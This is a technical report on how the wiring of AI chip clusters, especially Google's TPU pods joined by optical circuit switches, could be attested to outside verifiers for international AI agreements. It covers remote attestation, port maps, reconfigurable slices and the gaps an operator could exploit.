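# Optical circuit switches and the attestation of AI cluster topology

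## Attesting how AI chips are connected, and what an optical circuit switch does

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, joined by fast links so that they can share one computation. *Topology attestation* means signed evidence that shows which AI chips connect to which, and by what links, and that an outsider can check. The *prover* runs the cluster and makes claims about it, and the *verifier*, which could be a regulator, an auditor or another government, checks those claims. Engineers can already attest a version of this for a system of eight chips, but attesting the topology of a whole cluster remains a proposal.

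Software can rewire some clusters, which complicates attestation. Google connects its own AI accelerator chips, called TPUs, partly through *optical circuit switches* (OCSes), which join pairs of optical fibres by steering light from one into the other. On the operator's command, a switch can redirect the fibre from one group of chips to a different group in milliseconds, without anyone touching a cable. TPU v4 was the first supercomputer to use such switches, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Google also uses them in its ordinary data centre networks, and Urata, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mission Apollo* that the company deployed tens of thousands over about a decade. *PCCL* (2025), a proposal for optical links between AI chips, says that many machine-learning data centres use optical circuit switches, but gives only Google's as an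 example. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists rewiring by optical switch among the open challenges for the next generation of AI interconnects, so the practice may well spread.

Hardly any published work covers attestation and optical switching together, so conclusions about how they combine have to come mainly from engineering papers that Google and others wrote for other purposes.

### Why outsiders want the wiring diagram

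Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, as in arms control, a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same. They consider uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months. The verifier must check that the prover has described its declared uses of those chips accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

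The computation used in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful speed of each, times the duration. A run that takes 10,000 chips three months would take 1,000 chips two and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. In practice, then, capping training computation largely means limiting how many chips can work together, which depends on the links between them.

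Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure in which a verifier finds the chips, rules out the sites that could not support a large training run, and checks what the remaining sites are doing. The second step is fragile because, as they warn, distributed training, in which separate groups of chips cooperate on one model, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. A verifier who counts the chips in each building therefore learns rather little without also having some idea of which chips are connected to each other.

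Export policy raises the same issue. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models (Reuel et al., 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). Some proposals would limit the bandwidth between groups of chips.

A wiring diagram shows only what a cluster could do. Nine thousand linked chips could spend a month on small unrelated jobs or on a single large run, and a verifier would need other evidence to tell which.

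### How one device proves its state

Topology attestation builds on *remote attestation*, by which a device proves something about itself to a distant party. It depends on a *root of trust*, a component that the verifier has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives the example of a secret key in isolated memory. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the roles and messages for attestation in general. A typical exchange runs like this:

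1. The verifier generates an unpredictable number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to the device.
2. A protected part of the device measures the rest. Usually this means computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware, and reading some settings.
3. The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a private key that the rest of the device cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that this key belongs to a genuine device.
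5. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with *reference values*, such as the known fingerprints of approved firmware.

NVIDIA's recent AI chips follow this pattern. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each chip derives the key that signs its reports from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so changing the measured firmware would change the key. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Checking a report produces a list of findings. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes each field in that list, including whether the nonce matches, whether the signature is valid, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values.

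All of this depends on the key staying secret. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract its keys, since anyone who has them can forge evidence. This is hard to ensure when the owner is the prover, keeps the chips in its own building, and may be a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies the attestation of AI workloads as needing more research and development before it could be used for governance on AI accelerators. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could circumvent both on-chip and external monitoring devices until that work makes substantial progress.

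The verifier also needs to know the evidence's *freshness*, or how recent it is. The nonce proves that the device signed its report after the verifier asked, so the prover cannot replay an old report. But the measurement in the report may be much older than the signature, because a device can take a measurement at startup, store it, and sign it later. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure that the values still hold. They also describe dating evidence with signed timestamps, which need a trustworthy clock, or with epoch identifiers, which a third party sends to everyone at intervals. With any of these methods, the device's state can change immediately after it signs. This is usually tolerable for firmware, which an operator updates only occasionally, but it is much more serious for wiring that can change in milliseconds.

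### Why attesting every chip is not enough

In mathematics, a *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. A cluster's topology is a graph in which the points are chips and the lines are links. *Shiftfly* (2026), a design for a larger TPU interconnect, catalogues Google's existing interconnects as graphs. It lists Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, as having 9,216 chips with six links each. Each link joins two chips, so the full machine has 27,648 links.

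Attesting every chip in a cluster does not establish how the chips are connected. Four chips have six possible links among them, and each link is either present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs. Even if all four chips return attestation reports showing genuine hardware and approved firmware, those reports are compatible with every one of the 64 graphs, from four isolated chips to a fully connected set. For *n* chips the number of graphs is 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the ambiguity grows rapidly as chips are added. To reduce it, the verifier needs evidence about which chips are neighbours.

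NVIDIA has a working procedure for a small case, described in its *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*: eight H100 GPUs linked by four electronic switches called NVSwitches. The software challenges the GPUs with one nonce and the switches with another, and checks every device's evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, it then runs a separate check that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. The attestation formats include fields that such a check could use. A GPU's claims can include identifiers for its interfaces to the switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching field for a switch's interfaces to the GPUs. A verifier can compare the two lists to confirm a link from both ends.

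This case is about as easy as the problem gets, because each of the dozen devices can sign evidence and the system's maker knows the intended wiring in advance. *RFC 9334* also allows a looser arrangement, the *composite device*, and gives the example of a large router made of many modules. Each module produces evidence about itself, and a lead module collects it all and produces evidence about the layout of the whole. A false statement from the lead module could misreport where every link goes, even if every other module reported its own state correctly.

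Clusters are even harder to attest. Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem the remote attestation of *disaggregated machines*, which an operator assembles from pooled components as needed. They want verifiers to be able to tell which AI chips belong to the same cluster, partly because hardware-based checks on a workload usually require knowing which chips run it. They also noted in 2024 that secure execution on AI accelerators mostly did not extend across several chips. NVIDIA's procedure partly closes that gap, but it covers eight GPUs, roughly a thousandth of the number of chips in a full Ironwood machine.

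Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls the existing tools a patchwork. Processors, AI chips and network chips can each attest to their own identity and software. He proposes extending this to an entire data centre, along with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. He says this still requires research on the protocols and, equally, precise standards that a regulation or treaty could cite.

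### Four machines on two kinds of switch

The switches in NVIDIA's procedure are *packet switches*. Data travels in packets, each carrying its destination address, and the switch reads the address and forwards the packet through the right port. If four machines, A, B, C and D, are connected to one packet switch, A can send data to B, then to C a moment later, then to D, over the same cable. All six pairs of machines can communicate. The operator can set a forwarding rule in the switch to keep A and B from communicating with C and D. Because every packet passes through the switch's electronics, the switch can in principle count how much data each machine sends to each of the others.

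If an OCS replaces it, each machine has one fibre that carries light into the switch and one that carries light out. Inside the switch, small tilting mirrors steer each incoming beam to exactly one outgoing fibre. For two-way traffic, the machines have to pair off in one of three ways: A–B with C–D, A–C with B–D, or A–D with B–C. While A is paired with B, it has no path to C. Connecting A to C requires a new *port map*, the list of which switch ports are joined to each other at a given moment.

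Suppose each machine has a second pair of fibres, connected to a second OCS, and the first switch joins A–B and C–D. If the second joins B–C and D–A, the four machines form a ring. All four can then work on one job if each can pass on traffic for its neighbours, as TPUs do with a router built into every chip. If the second switch instead repeats A–B and C–D, the machines form two separate pairs with doubled links. Each switch has three possible port maps, so there are nine combinations, of which six produce a ring and three produce separate pairs. The chips, fibres, switches and firmware are the same in all nine, so a verifier who attested every device without asking for the port maps would get the same answers each time.

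Real switches are larger. Palomar, which Google designed for itself, has 136 ports on each side and can join any input to any output. That permits 136! (136 factorial) port maps, a number with 233 digits, but recording the current map takes only 136 entries, so the volume of evidence is not the obstacle. A physical restriction also helps the verifier. In Google's design, a circuit can only join fibres on the same switch (*Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, 2026).

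Operators accept one-to-one connections because optical circuit switches offer large advantages. Urata and colleagues say Palomar costs less per port than packet switches with equivalent throughput. It adds very little delay, whereas they estimate that each pass through a comparable packet switch adds tens or even hundreds of nanoseconds. Operators can also keep it when they upgrade to faster transceivers (the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back), because its mirrors reflect light whatever the data rate or protocol.

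Engineers often describe this kind of switching as "passive", a term Urata and colleagues apply to the optical path. Nothing along that path converts the light into an electrical signal or reads a packet, so the switch has no addresses to log and no packets to count. Electronics around the path control the mirrors that direct the light. A CPU receives the operator's port commands and passes them to an FPGA, a reprogrammable logic chip, which controls the high-voltage boards that tilt the mirrors. Cameras help keep the mirrors aligned. The CPU runs Linux, with the same base software as Google's packet switches, and the whole unit draws at most 108 watts. An OCS therefore contains a computer, and a suitably designed one could hold a key and sign a report.

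### Three questions

A prover can sign a graph of a cluster's topology, but the graph describes only one moment. The topology can change, and the rules under discussion concern training runs that last for months. A verifier would need a history of the wiring with no gaps long enough to matter, which ordinary attestation, with its nonces and reference values, does not provide.

An optical circuit switch (OCS) never reads packets, but it could sign its port map and so act as a *witness*, a component whose signed report serves as evidence about the cluster. The port map shows only which ports are connected, such as port 12 to port 87. The verifier wants to know which chips are at the far ends of those two fibres. That information has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the chips themselves or from an inspector who follows the cables.

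These fabrics could make it easier to split a cluster or hide part of one. In the example of four machines, changing only the port map turns two separate pairs into one ring of four, so an operator could show an inspector the pairs and run the ring afterwards. But the same switches also gather many of the important links into a limited number of software-controlled boxes, so a verifier would at least know where to look.

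## Google's TPU pods: wiring that is set for each job

A TPU v4 pod has 48 optical circuit switches. They carry a quarter of the links among the pod's 4,096 chips, while circuit boards and copper cables carry the rest. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the machine, and *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs it.

Google's earlier pods had permanent wiring. A TPU v3 pod joined 1,024 chips in a 32×32 *torus*, a grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. If a job needed 256 chips, the scheduler had to find 256 idle ones side by side. Nobody could use the pod until technicians had installed and tested every chip and cable. The old design would be easier for a verifier, though, because one inspection of the cabling would stay valid until somebody moved a cable.

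### From four chips to 4,096

A v4 pod is built from *cubes*, which are racks of 64 chips. Each rack holds 16 circuit boards with four TPUs each, and the chips logically form a 4×4×4 block. Each chip has six links, two along each of the axes x, y and z. The block has 16 lines of four chips along each axis, and each line has three links inside the block, which makes 144 internal links. Google has kept this layout, and *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) gives the same total for the newer Ironwood rack, made up of 64 traces on circuit boards and 80 copper cables.

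Each of the block's 6 faces has 16 chips with a link pointing outwards, so 6 × 16 = 96 links leave the rack as optical fibres. A corner chip belongs to three faces and has three fibres, and the eight chips in the middle have none. The 64 chips have six links each, which makes 384 link ends. The internal links use 288 of these and the fibres use the other 96.

In a torus, each line of chips closes into a ring, so the last chip in a line needs a path back to the first. In a single cube, those two chips sit at matching positions on opposite faces, and Google runs both their fibres to the same switch. A cube's 96 fibres therefore go to 48 switches, 16 for each axis. Since every cube has the same cabling, each switch receives two fibres from each of the 64 cubes, which takes 128 ports. Eight more ports are spares for testing and repairs.

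An OCS joins a port on one side of the switch to a port on the other. Each cube has two opposite faces on each axis, here called + and −. *TPUv7*, an analysts' account of Ironwood (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), reports that the + fibres go to one side of the switch and the − fibres to the other. A + face can therefore connect to the − face of any cube, including its own, but never to another + face. A chip also cannot connect optically to a chip at a different position on the opposite face, because their fibres run to different switches. A verifier could reject any claimed topology that broke these rules, since it would require different cabling.

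With every cube connected, a v4 pod has 12,288 links between chips. Of these, 9,216 are fixed inside the cubes and 3,072 run through the switches. A verifier who is satisfied about what is inside each rack needs evidence only about the links that run through the switches, which are a quarter of the total but determine which racks work together.

### Following one job

Suppose a user asks for 512 chips in an 8×8×8 shape, which takes eight cubes. The request goes to Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. When the job's turn comes, Borg picks eight cubes and publishes a request to connect them. A separate service, the *Pod Manager*, regularly checks for these requests. It gives each cube a coordinate in a 2×2×2 arrangement, works out which cubes are neighbours, and converts each pair into port connections. It then compares these connections with its stored copy of the current configuration and sends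 commands only for those that have to change.

The switches turn their mirrors, and the Pod Manager confirms to Borg that the connections are in place. If a hardware fault prevents a connection, the Pod Manager rejects the set and Borg can propose other cubes.

Borg next sends the job's programs to the host machines. A preflight check runs a small sample workload and compares hardware readings with known good values. A library called libtpunet, which runs inside the user's job, then scans each chip's links to find its neighbours. It searches outwards from chip to chip to confirm that the slice has the shape the user requested. It numbers the chips and writes a *forwarding table* into each one, listing where to send packets for every destination. Finally, it enables each link, with a hardware handshake between its two ends, and the job can start.

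The Pod Manager now has a description of the slice's planned connections, and libtpunet has a description of the connections it detected. A verifier would want this kind of cross-check, but Google built it to catch faults, and Google's own software produces both descriptions.

The Pod Manager also depends on a database that records which chips are in each cube and which port each fibre runs to. Borg uses the same database, and both services treat it as the source of truth. The database makes it possible to tell which chips a setting such as "port 12 to port 87" connects. But in an attestation scheme, the prover would write the database. A program on every host continuously checks the cable connections against it, which would reveal some mistakes. Checking the database by hand would be laborious. Makhija's slides show Ironwood's fibres passing through patch panels and pre-installed bundles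 on the way to the switches, so an inspector would have to follow each fibre through several joints.

Jobs smaller than a cube run on the fixed links inside one rack, without using the OCS mirrors, so the OCSes hold no information about them.

### Eight cubes as one slice, then as two

The table labels the eight cubes A to H. It shows one way to join them as a single slice of 512 chips, and then as two slices of 256 chips, with A to D in one and E to H in the other. "A–E" means that A's + face connects to E's − face, and E's + face to A's − face.

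| Switches | One 8×8×8 slice | Two 4×8×8 slices | Two twisted 4×8×8 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for the x axis | A–E, B–F, C–G, D–H | Each cube to itself | A–D, B–C, E–H, F–G |
| 16 for the y axis | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | Same | Same |
| 16 for the z axis | A–C, B–D, E–G, F–H | Same | Same |

Splitting the large slice changes only the x switches. Each one replaces its eight circuits between the two halves with eight that connect each cube's + face to its own − face. In total, this changes 128 of the 1,536 links in the eight cubes. Nobody moves a cable, and the total number of links stays the same, but no direct TPU-to-TPU path remains between the two halves.

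The other 32 switches would receive no commands, because the Pod Manager leaves unchanged connections alone. A verifier with accurate signed port maps from all 32 of them, two thirds of the switches, still could not tell one 512-chip machine from two 256-chip machines. Evidence from all three axes is necessary. (The Pod Manager can put any cube at any coordinate, so in practice it might rearrange more circuits than this.)

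The 16 switches for one axis all join the same pairs of cubes, however, so a false report from one would conflict with the reports from the other 15. This redundancy would help a verifier find a single faulty or altered switch, but it would help much less against an operator who controls all 48.

The last column shows a *twisted torus*, in which some links that would normally wrap around to the same cube connect to a different one. This shortens the longest routes in slices with unequal sides. Jouppi and colleagues measured throughput with every chip sending data to every other. Twisting increased it by a factor of 1.31 on a 4×8×8 slice and 1.63 on a 4×4×8 slice.

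### What the slices look like in practice

Jouppi and colleagues also sampled the slices in use on one day in November 2022:

| Chips in the slice | Share |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 64 | 29% |
| 64 | 14% |
| 128–192 | 18% |
| 256–384 | 12% |
| 512–768 | 13% |
| 1,024–1,536 | 4% |
| 2,048–3,072 | 8% |

Most slices were small, but 5.7% had the shape 12×16×16, which is 3,072 chips, or three quarters of a pod. If the percentages count slices, as they appear to, slices of that shape accounted for more than 40% of the chips in the sample, without adjusting for how long each job ran. A verifier concerned with large training runs might therefore be able to focus on fairly few slices.

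Users could choose the shape of their slice. Twisted tori made up 28% of the sample and 86% of the slices that could be twisted. A 512-chip slice can be 8×8×8, 4×8×16 or 4×4×32, and the best choice depends on how the user divides the model among the chips. Searching for a better shape and division gave 2.3 times the throughput of a novice's setup in one test on a language model, and 1.2 times that of an expert's setup for GPT-3 pre-training. Operators therefore have ordinary reasons to rewire a pod, so a changed topology is not suspicious in itself.

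The cubes in a slice can also be anywhere in the pod. For a 256-chip job, Borg can use any four idle cubes from the 64 racks, which are arranged in eight rows. An inspector in the room could not tell from a rack's position which other racks were in its slice.

Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of connection changes per pod per day. A rate of 40,000 a day would average about one every two seconds, though the changes presumably come in bursts as jobs start. Large and long-running jobs cause changes too, because Google reschedules them around maintenance and failures. A training run that lasts months would probably stop several times, reload a saved copy of its state and continue on a different set of cubes, so a verifier would have to follow it through a series of port maps.

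On an average day, 0.08% of a pod's host machines, 0.005% of its inter-chip cables and 0.04% of its OCSes fail. A pod has 1,024 hosts and 48 OCSes, so about four hosts fail every five days and one OCS every seven weeks. If a host fails, the job can restart on other cubes. A failed OCS affects every cube in the pod, because each cube has two fibres running to that OCS, but the chips can send packets around the missing links. In tests on nine workloads, this rerouting slowed training by 0.5% to 8.6%.

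By combining spare cubes with this rerouting, Google reached 99.98% system availability, with hardware outages affecting about 1% of training jobs. Evidence from an honest operator would therefore sometimes be missing a switch. A verifier would have to tolerate such gaps, but would also need a way to confirm that the switch was really out of service.

### Why a new slice takes seconds

The mirrors move in milliseconds, but *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, states that rearranging a pod's cubes into a new torus takes around 10 seconds.

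Turning the mirrors is only one step. The Pod Manager has to detect the request, calculate the connections, send commands to as many as 48 switches and wait for them to finish. The transceivers at the ends of each new circuit then have to establish a working link, and Borg waits for the links to stabilise before it sends out the job. Zu and colleagues give the order of these steps but not how long each takes, so any division of the 10 seconds among them is a guess. It is also unclear whether the 10 seconds include the preflight check and libtpunet's work.

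This affects how often a verifier would need to check the port map. If each useful rearrangement took 10 seconds to set up, checking every few seconds might catch them all. But that figure reflects Google's software in 2023, and faster software could reduce it. The speed of the mirrors is a firmer limit, but a verifier relying on it would need to check much more often.

### One topology per job

A v4 slice keeps the same topology and forwarding tables for the whole job. A verifier could therefore determine the wiring for the entire run from the port map at the start and evidence that no circuit in the slice changed before the end.

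Jouppi and colleagues, however, describe this as a choice and "not a fundamental limitation" of the switch. Zu and colleagues planned to relax the restriction. If a cube failed, a standby cube would take over and receive the chips' state directly, without the job reloading a saved copy from storage. That would change which cubes make up the slice while the job was running.

It is not clear how far Google has taken this. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, TPU 8t, the company's current training system, automatically reroutes around faulty links without interrupting a job. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that when a chip fails, the system drops it, allocates a spare and restarts the job from a checkpoint. A verifier should probably not assume the topology will stay fixed throughout a job unless the operator has committed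 to that.

### How isolated the slices are

Jouppi and colleagues say the OCSes provide "air gapped" isolation between slices, which improves security when several customers share a pod. In the example above, this is true of the direct links between chips. After the split, no fibre path joins A–D to E–H, so no program in one half can send a packet to the other over the inter-chip interconnect (ICI).

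But "air gapped" usually describes a machine with no network connection, and the hosts in these slices remain on the data centre network, which carries training data in and can carry results between slices. The gap also lasts only as long as the port map, which the operator can change with a command. It therefore protects customers from each other but doesn't protect a verifier against the operator.

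Slices smaller than a cube may be connected by copper links, which the optical switches' mirrors cannot interrupt, so their separation depends on software. For example, when a job uses just one chip, Borg's program on the host disables the links to the other chips on the board.

### Ironwood and the eighth generation

Ironwood, which Google introduced in 2025, uses the same 64-chip cube, and its pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. The chip count is not a power of two because Google wanted spares. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* explains that the pod can run four 2,048-chip jobs on 128 cubes and keep the other 16 as substitutes. A normal Ironwood pod may therefore have 1,024 idle chips, and a verifier would have to keep track of them as well as the declared slices.

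With 96 fibres per cube, the pod needs 13,824 ports. Patel and colleagues calculate that 48 switches with 144 ports on each side would provide exactly that number. By the same count, the 64 cubes of a v4 pod would fill only 64 of the 136 ports on each side of a Palomar switch, but Jouppi and colleagues describe 128 working ports and eight spares. Neither group explains the difference. A verifier would need to resolve it, because an attested port map is of little use to a verifier that doesn't know which ports have fibres attached.

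*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that a TPU 8t pod has up to 9,600 chips and still uses a 3D torus. ServeTheHome reports that the pod has 300 racks and that its OCSes can form slices of any size or shape. A full pod therefore has 32 chips per rack. If Google has kept the 64-chip cube, the pod contains 150 cubes, each spanning two racks. If not, the basic unit has changed, and so has the part of the graph that a verifier could treat as fixed.

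TPU 8i, the companion system for running models, has a different layout called *Boardfly*. Four chips form a ring on a board. Copper cables join eight boards into a fully connected group of 32 chips, and OCSes join up to 36 groups, for a maximum of 1,152 chips. Each board has 16 external links and uses 11 of them inside its group. The remaining five per board give each group 40 links, enough to connect it directly to each of the other 35.

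Boardfly is faster than a torus because a packet needs at most seven hops to reach the farthest chip, while it may need 16 in a 1,024-chip torus of 8×8×16. Gupta and Mugazambi also mention a limit of 1,024 active chips, which would leave four groups as spares, though they do not call them spares. ServeTheHome adds that the 8i supports several topologies, including Boardfly. A verifier therefore could not assume that a TPU pod should form a torus, and would need separate reference topologies for each system. Google announced two more systems, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, in November 2026.

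### The links between pods

Even a perfect map of a pod would not show whether other pods were training the same model. Google trained Gemini Ultra on v4 pods in several data centres. Each pod split the model across its chips and worked on different training data, and the pods combined their results over Google's ordinary networks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre, and the system made useful progress 93% of the time.

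Google's general data centre network, Jupiter, used to have a top layer of packet switches that connected large blocks of equipment. Through the Apollo project, Google replaced that layer with OCSes. A 2022 design allowed for up to 256 of them, in four zones. Patel and colleagues estimate that a network of this kind could connect 16 Ironwood pods, or 147,456 chips.

These switches would provide weaker evidence than the ones inside a pod. A circuit between two blocks carries packets for many machines, and packet switches inside the blocks decide where each packet goes. The port map would show how much capacity joins the blocks, but not which chips used it. A missing circuit would not prove that two pods were separate, because in principle their packets could travel through a third block.

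For TPU 8t, Google built a dedicated network called Virgo to connect the pods, though the racks still use Jupiter to reach storage and other services. Virgo has two layers of switches, apparently packet switches, with many ports each. It can link more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 full pods, in a single fabric. Gupta and Mugazambi say that, with suitable software, a single training cluster can extend to more than a million chips. A rule limiting the size of a slice, or even a pod, would therefore not by itself limit the size of a training run.

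### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Until recently, Google operated the TPUs itself and rented them to outside customers through its cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Alphabet first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to its chief financial officer. She did not name the customers or describe the arrangements. By November, Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, though that figure seems to include those who use Google's cloud.

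Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 Ironwood chips, in finished racks, for sites that Google does not run, and rent another 600,000 from Google. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production. According to its headline, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, the chips are in Meta's own buildings. Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*).

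TPUs are now installed at sites that Google does not run. These sites may not all have full pods with optical switches, and it is unclear who controls the switches where they exist. In the v4 design, Google ran Borg, the Pod Manager and the cabling database on its own systems. A pod at one of these sites would need some equivalent.

If Google operated that software remotely, the company that owned the chips would not control their wiring. Google could then give a verifier evidence that did not depend entirely on the owner's word, although it would be vouching for its own customer. If the owner ran the software, it would control the chips, the port maps and the database, much as Google does in its own data centres. Contractors may also be involved. In Anthropic's case, Patel and colleagues expected a cloud company called Fluidstack to do the cabling and acceptance testing, so Fluidstack's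 staff might know better than anyone which fibre runs to which port. An agreement that required "the operator" to attest a pod's topology would have to specify which of these companies is the operator.

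## What the Palomar switch can and cannot witness

Google's Palomar switch has two cameras that photograph its mirrors to keep them aligned. The switch could also use these images to report where the mirrors actually point, along with where the operator told them to point. The cameras do not show which chips are at the ends of the fibres, though, and the published design lacks some of the protections a verifier would need before trusting the images.

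### The path of the light

Fibres enter the switch through a *collimator array*, which holds the fibre ends in a grid behind a matching grid of tiny lenses. Each lens turns the light from one fibre into a narrow, parallel beam. The beam crosses open space to a mirror on one chip, reflects to a mirror on a second chip, and passes through another collimator array into the outgoing fibre.

Each mirror tilts about two axes. In Lumentum's switches, which use the same principle, the first mirror aims the beam at a chosen second mirror, which directs it into the fibre (Lumentum, *MEMS Mirrors and the Evolution of Optical Switching in AI Data Centers*). To join input 12 to output 87, mirror 12 on the first chip must point at mirror 87 on the second, and mirror 87 must be angled to send the beam from mirror 12 into the output fibre. If either angle is wrong, the light misses the fibre.

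Voltages hold the mirrors in place. According to Urata and colleagues, each chip has 176 mirrors, and Google uses the best 136. During manufacturing, Google finds each switch's best voltages for all 18,496 (136 × 136) pairings of an input with an output and stores them in a table on that switch.

### The monitoring beam and the cameras

The data travel on light with a wavelength of around 1,300 nanometres (nm). A separate laser source illuminates each mirror chip at 850 nm. Dichroic splitters, which separate light by wavelength, send the reflected 850 nm light to a camera. Each of the two cameras records one chip, with a spot of light for each mirror that moves when the mirror tilts.

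Setting up a circuit takes four steps:

1. The CPU receives a command to join two ports.
2. The driver boards apply the stored voltages for that pair, which puts both mirrors roughly in position.
3. Software finds the two mirrors' spots in the camera images and compares them with their best positions.
4. The software adjusts the voltages until the spots reach those positions.

Liu, Urata and colleagues (2023) say in *Lightwave Fabrics* that this made the switch cheaper and easier to manufacture, because conventional designs can need a separate monitor or light detector for each mirror.

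The geometry also means that each circuit should appear in both images. In the example above, the first camera would show mirror 12 pointing at mirror 87, and the second would show mirror 87 set for a beam from mirror 12. Software could derive a port map from each image and check that the two match. Neither paper describes Google doing this. The control loop needs only each spot's distance from its target. But the switch must already have the target positions for each pair of ports, so reading a port map from the images would probably require new software but no new optics.

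The cameras measure only mirror angles. *Programmable injector grid plate* (2024), a patent on a switch with much the same layout, states that the monitoring path carries no data. Unplugging a fibre from the front of the switch would not change the images. A design that Fujitsu first filed for patent in 2004 would come closer to observing the circuit itself, because its monitoring light follows the same path as the traffic and a camera records the light that scatters off the mirrors or the output lenses.

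Camera images can also mislead without any tampering. Another patent, *Multi-axis MEMS mirror parking* (2023), explains that a switch tilts its unused mirrors so far that their spots fall outside the area the software examines. If a voltage channel fails, one of these spots can drift back into the region assigned to a working mirror, which can cause the switch to misdirect signals. An untampered switch could therefore occasionally sign a wrong port map, and a verifier would need a way to handle such errors.

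### Five claims a switch could sign

The table lists five claims about a circuit, from the easiest for a switch to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Does Palomar's published design support it? | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The port map the operator commanded | Yes | Which commands the control software received |
| The port map the cameras observe | The optics do, but Google has not described the software | Where the mirrors pointed |
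| Whether light passes through a port | No | That something was transmitting on the circuit |
| Which chip is at the far end of each fibre | No, and no OCS could by itself | Which chips have a direct link |
| What the data are | No, and no OCS could | What the chips were sending each other |

Palomar's CPU receives every port command, so signing the commanded map would be simple. But the Pod Manager already stores the same information, and the operator controls both the switch and the Pod Manager. A signature would mainly prevent the operator from changing its account later.

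The observed map is more useful because it includes a physical measurement. It would reveal a mirror that failed to move, or one that moved without a recorded command. Neither paper gives the cameras' frame rate, so it is unclear how brief a change the cameras could record.

Palomar's published design has no detector that measures whether light is passing through a port. Google gets this information from the transceivers at the ends of the links. Liu and colleagues published the error rates for about 6,144 receiving ports in a TPU v4 pod over several days, and all were about a hundred times lower than the maximum that the error correction can handle. They also said in 2023 that Google was developing a 300-port switch with link-quality monitoring, so newer switches may be able to support a claim that light is passing through a port.

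No OCS can identify the chips by itself, because it never reads packets, and transceivers of the same model all use the same wavelengths. If a technician swapped the fibres from two cubes, the camera images and the commanded map would stay the same, and the optical power readings would barely change. The signed reports would all still be accurate, but the verifier would construct the wrong graph from them.

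For the same reason, no OCS can report what data it carries. Even light in a port is weak evidence that the link is in use, because transceivers usually keep transmitting when they have no data to send.

### Turning the images into evidence

A verifier would want the switch to sign its observed port map with a key that the operator cannot extract. The published papers on Palomar do not mention a device key or secure boot (which allows only approved software to run at startup). Google may have added both without describing them, since the papers are about optics and reliability.

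Where the key is stored would matter, because technicians can replace all the circuit boards at the back of a Palomar, including the main CPU board. A key on that board would identify only the board, which could later end up in a different switch. It would be safer to put the key in the optical core, the separate unit that holds the mirrors, lenses and cameras, or at least to have an inspector record which board belongs with which core. The table of 18,496 voltage settings might also help identify a core, because each core's mirrors need slightly different voltages and a table from another core should fit badly. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work reliably.

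As in ordinary remote attestation, the key would also need to sign measurements of the software. For Palomar, these would cover the Linux system, the image-processing code and the configuration of the FPGA that passes on the voltage settings. The calibration table needs the same protection, because it maps mirror angles to ports and a changed table could produce a false port map from genuine images. The simplest solution would be for the manufacturer to sign the table when it calibrates the switch.

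The cameras are harder to protect. A nonce cannot prove that the images used for a report are recent, or that they came from those cameras. Each camera could sign its own images, or the manufacturer could seal the cameras and the signing chip inside one enclosure.

Two features described in the patents might help a verifier check that the monitoring video is live, without disturbing traffic. The programmable injector uses a liquid crystal panel to block individual monitoring beams, which leaves dark spots in the image. If the verifier chose which beams to block, an old recording would show the wrong pattern. The parking patent describes a similar test for faults, in which the switch moves unused mirrors between several positions on a schedule and checks that each spot arrives. Neither test would help much if the operator had altered the software that processes the images, because that software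 would also have access to the expected pattern. The patents propose these features for maintenance, and their use in attestation is speculative.

An inspector should also check for ports missing from a signed map. Each chip has 40 mirrors beyond the 136 in use, and some of them form working connections that Google keeps as manufacturing spares. Urata and colleagues' description suggests that their fibres never reach the front panel. An inspector could confirm this at installation, before anyone seals the switch.

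### Which fibre is in which port

With all these protections, the verifier would have good evidence that port 12 was joined to port 87. It would still need to know which fibres were in those ports. A full v4 pod has 6,144 fibres, and the operator owns the database that lists them.
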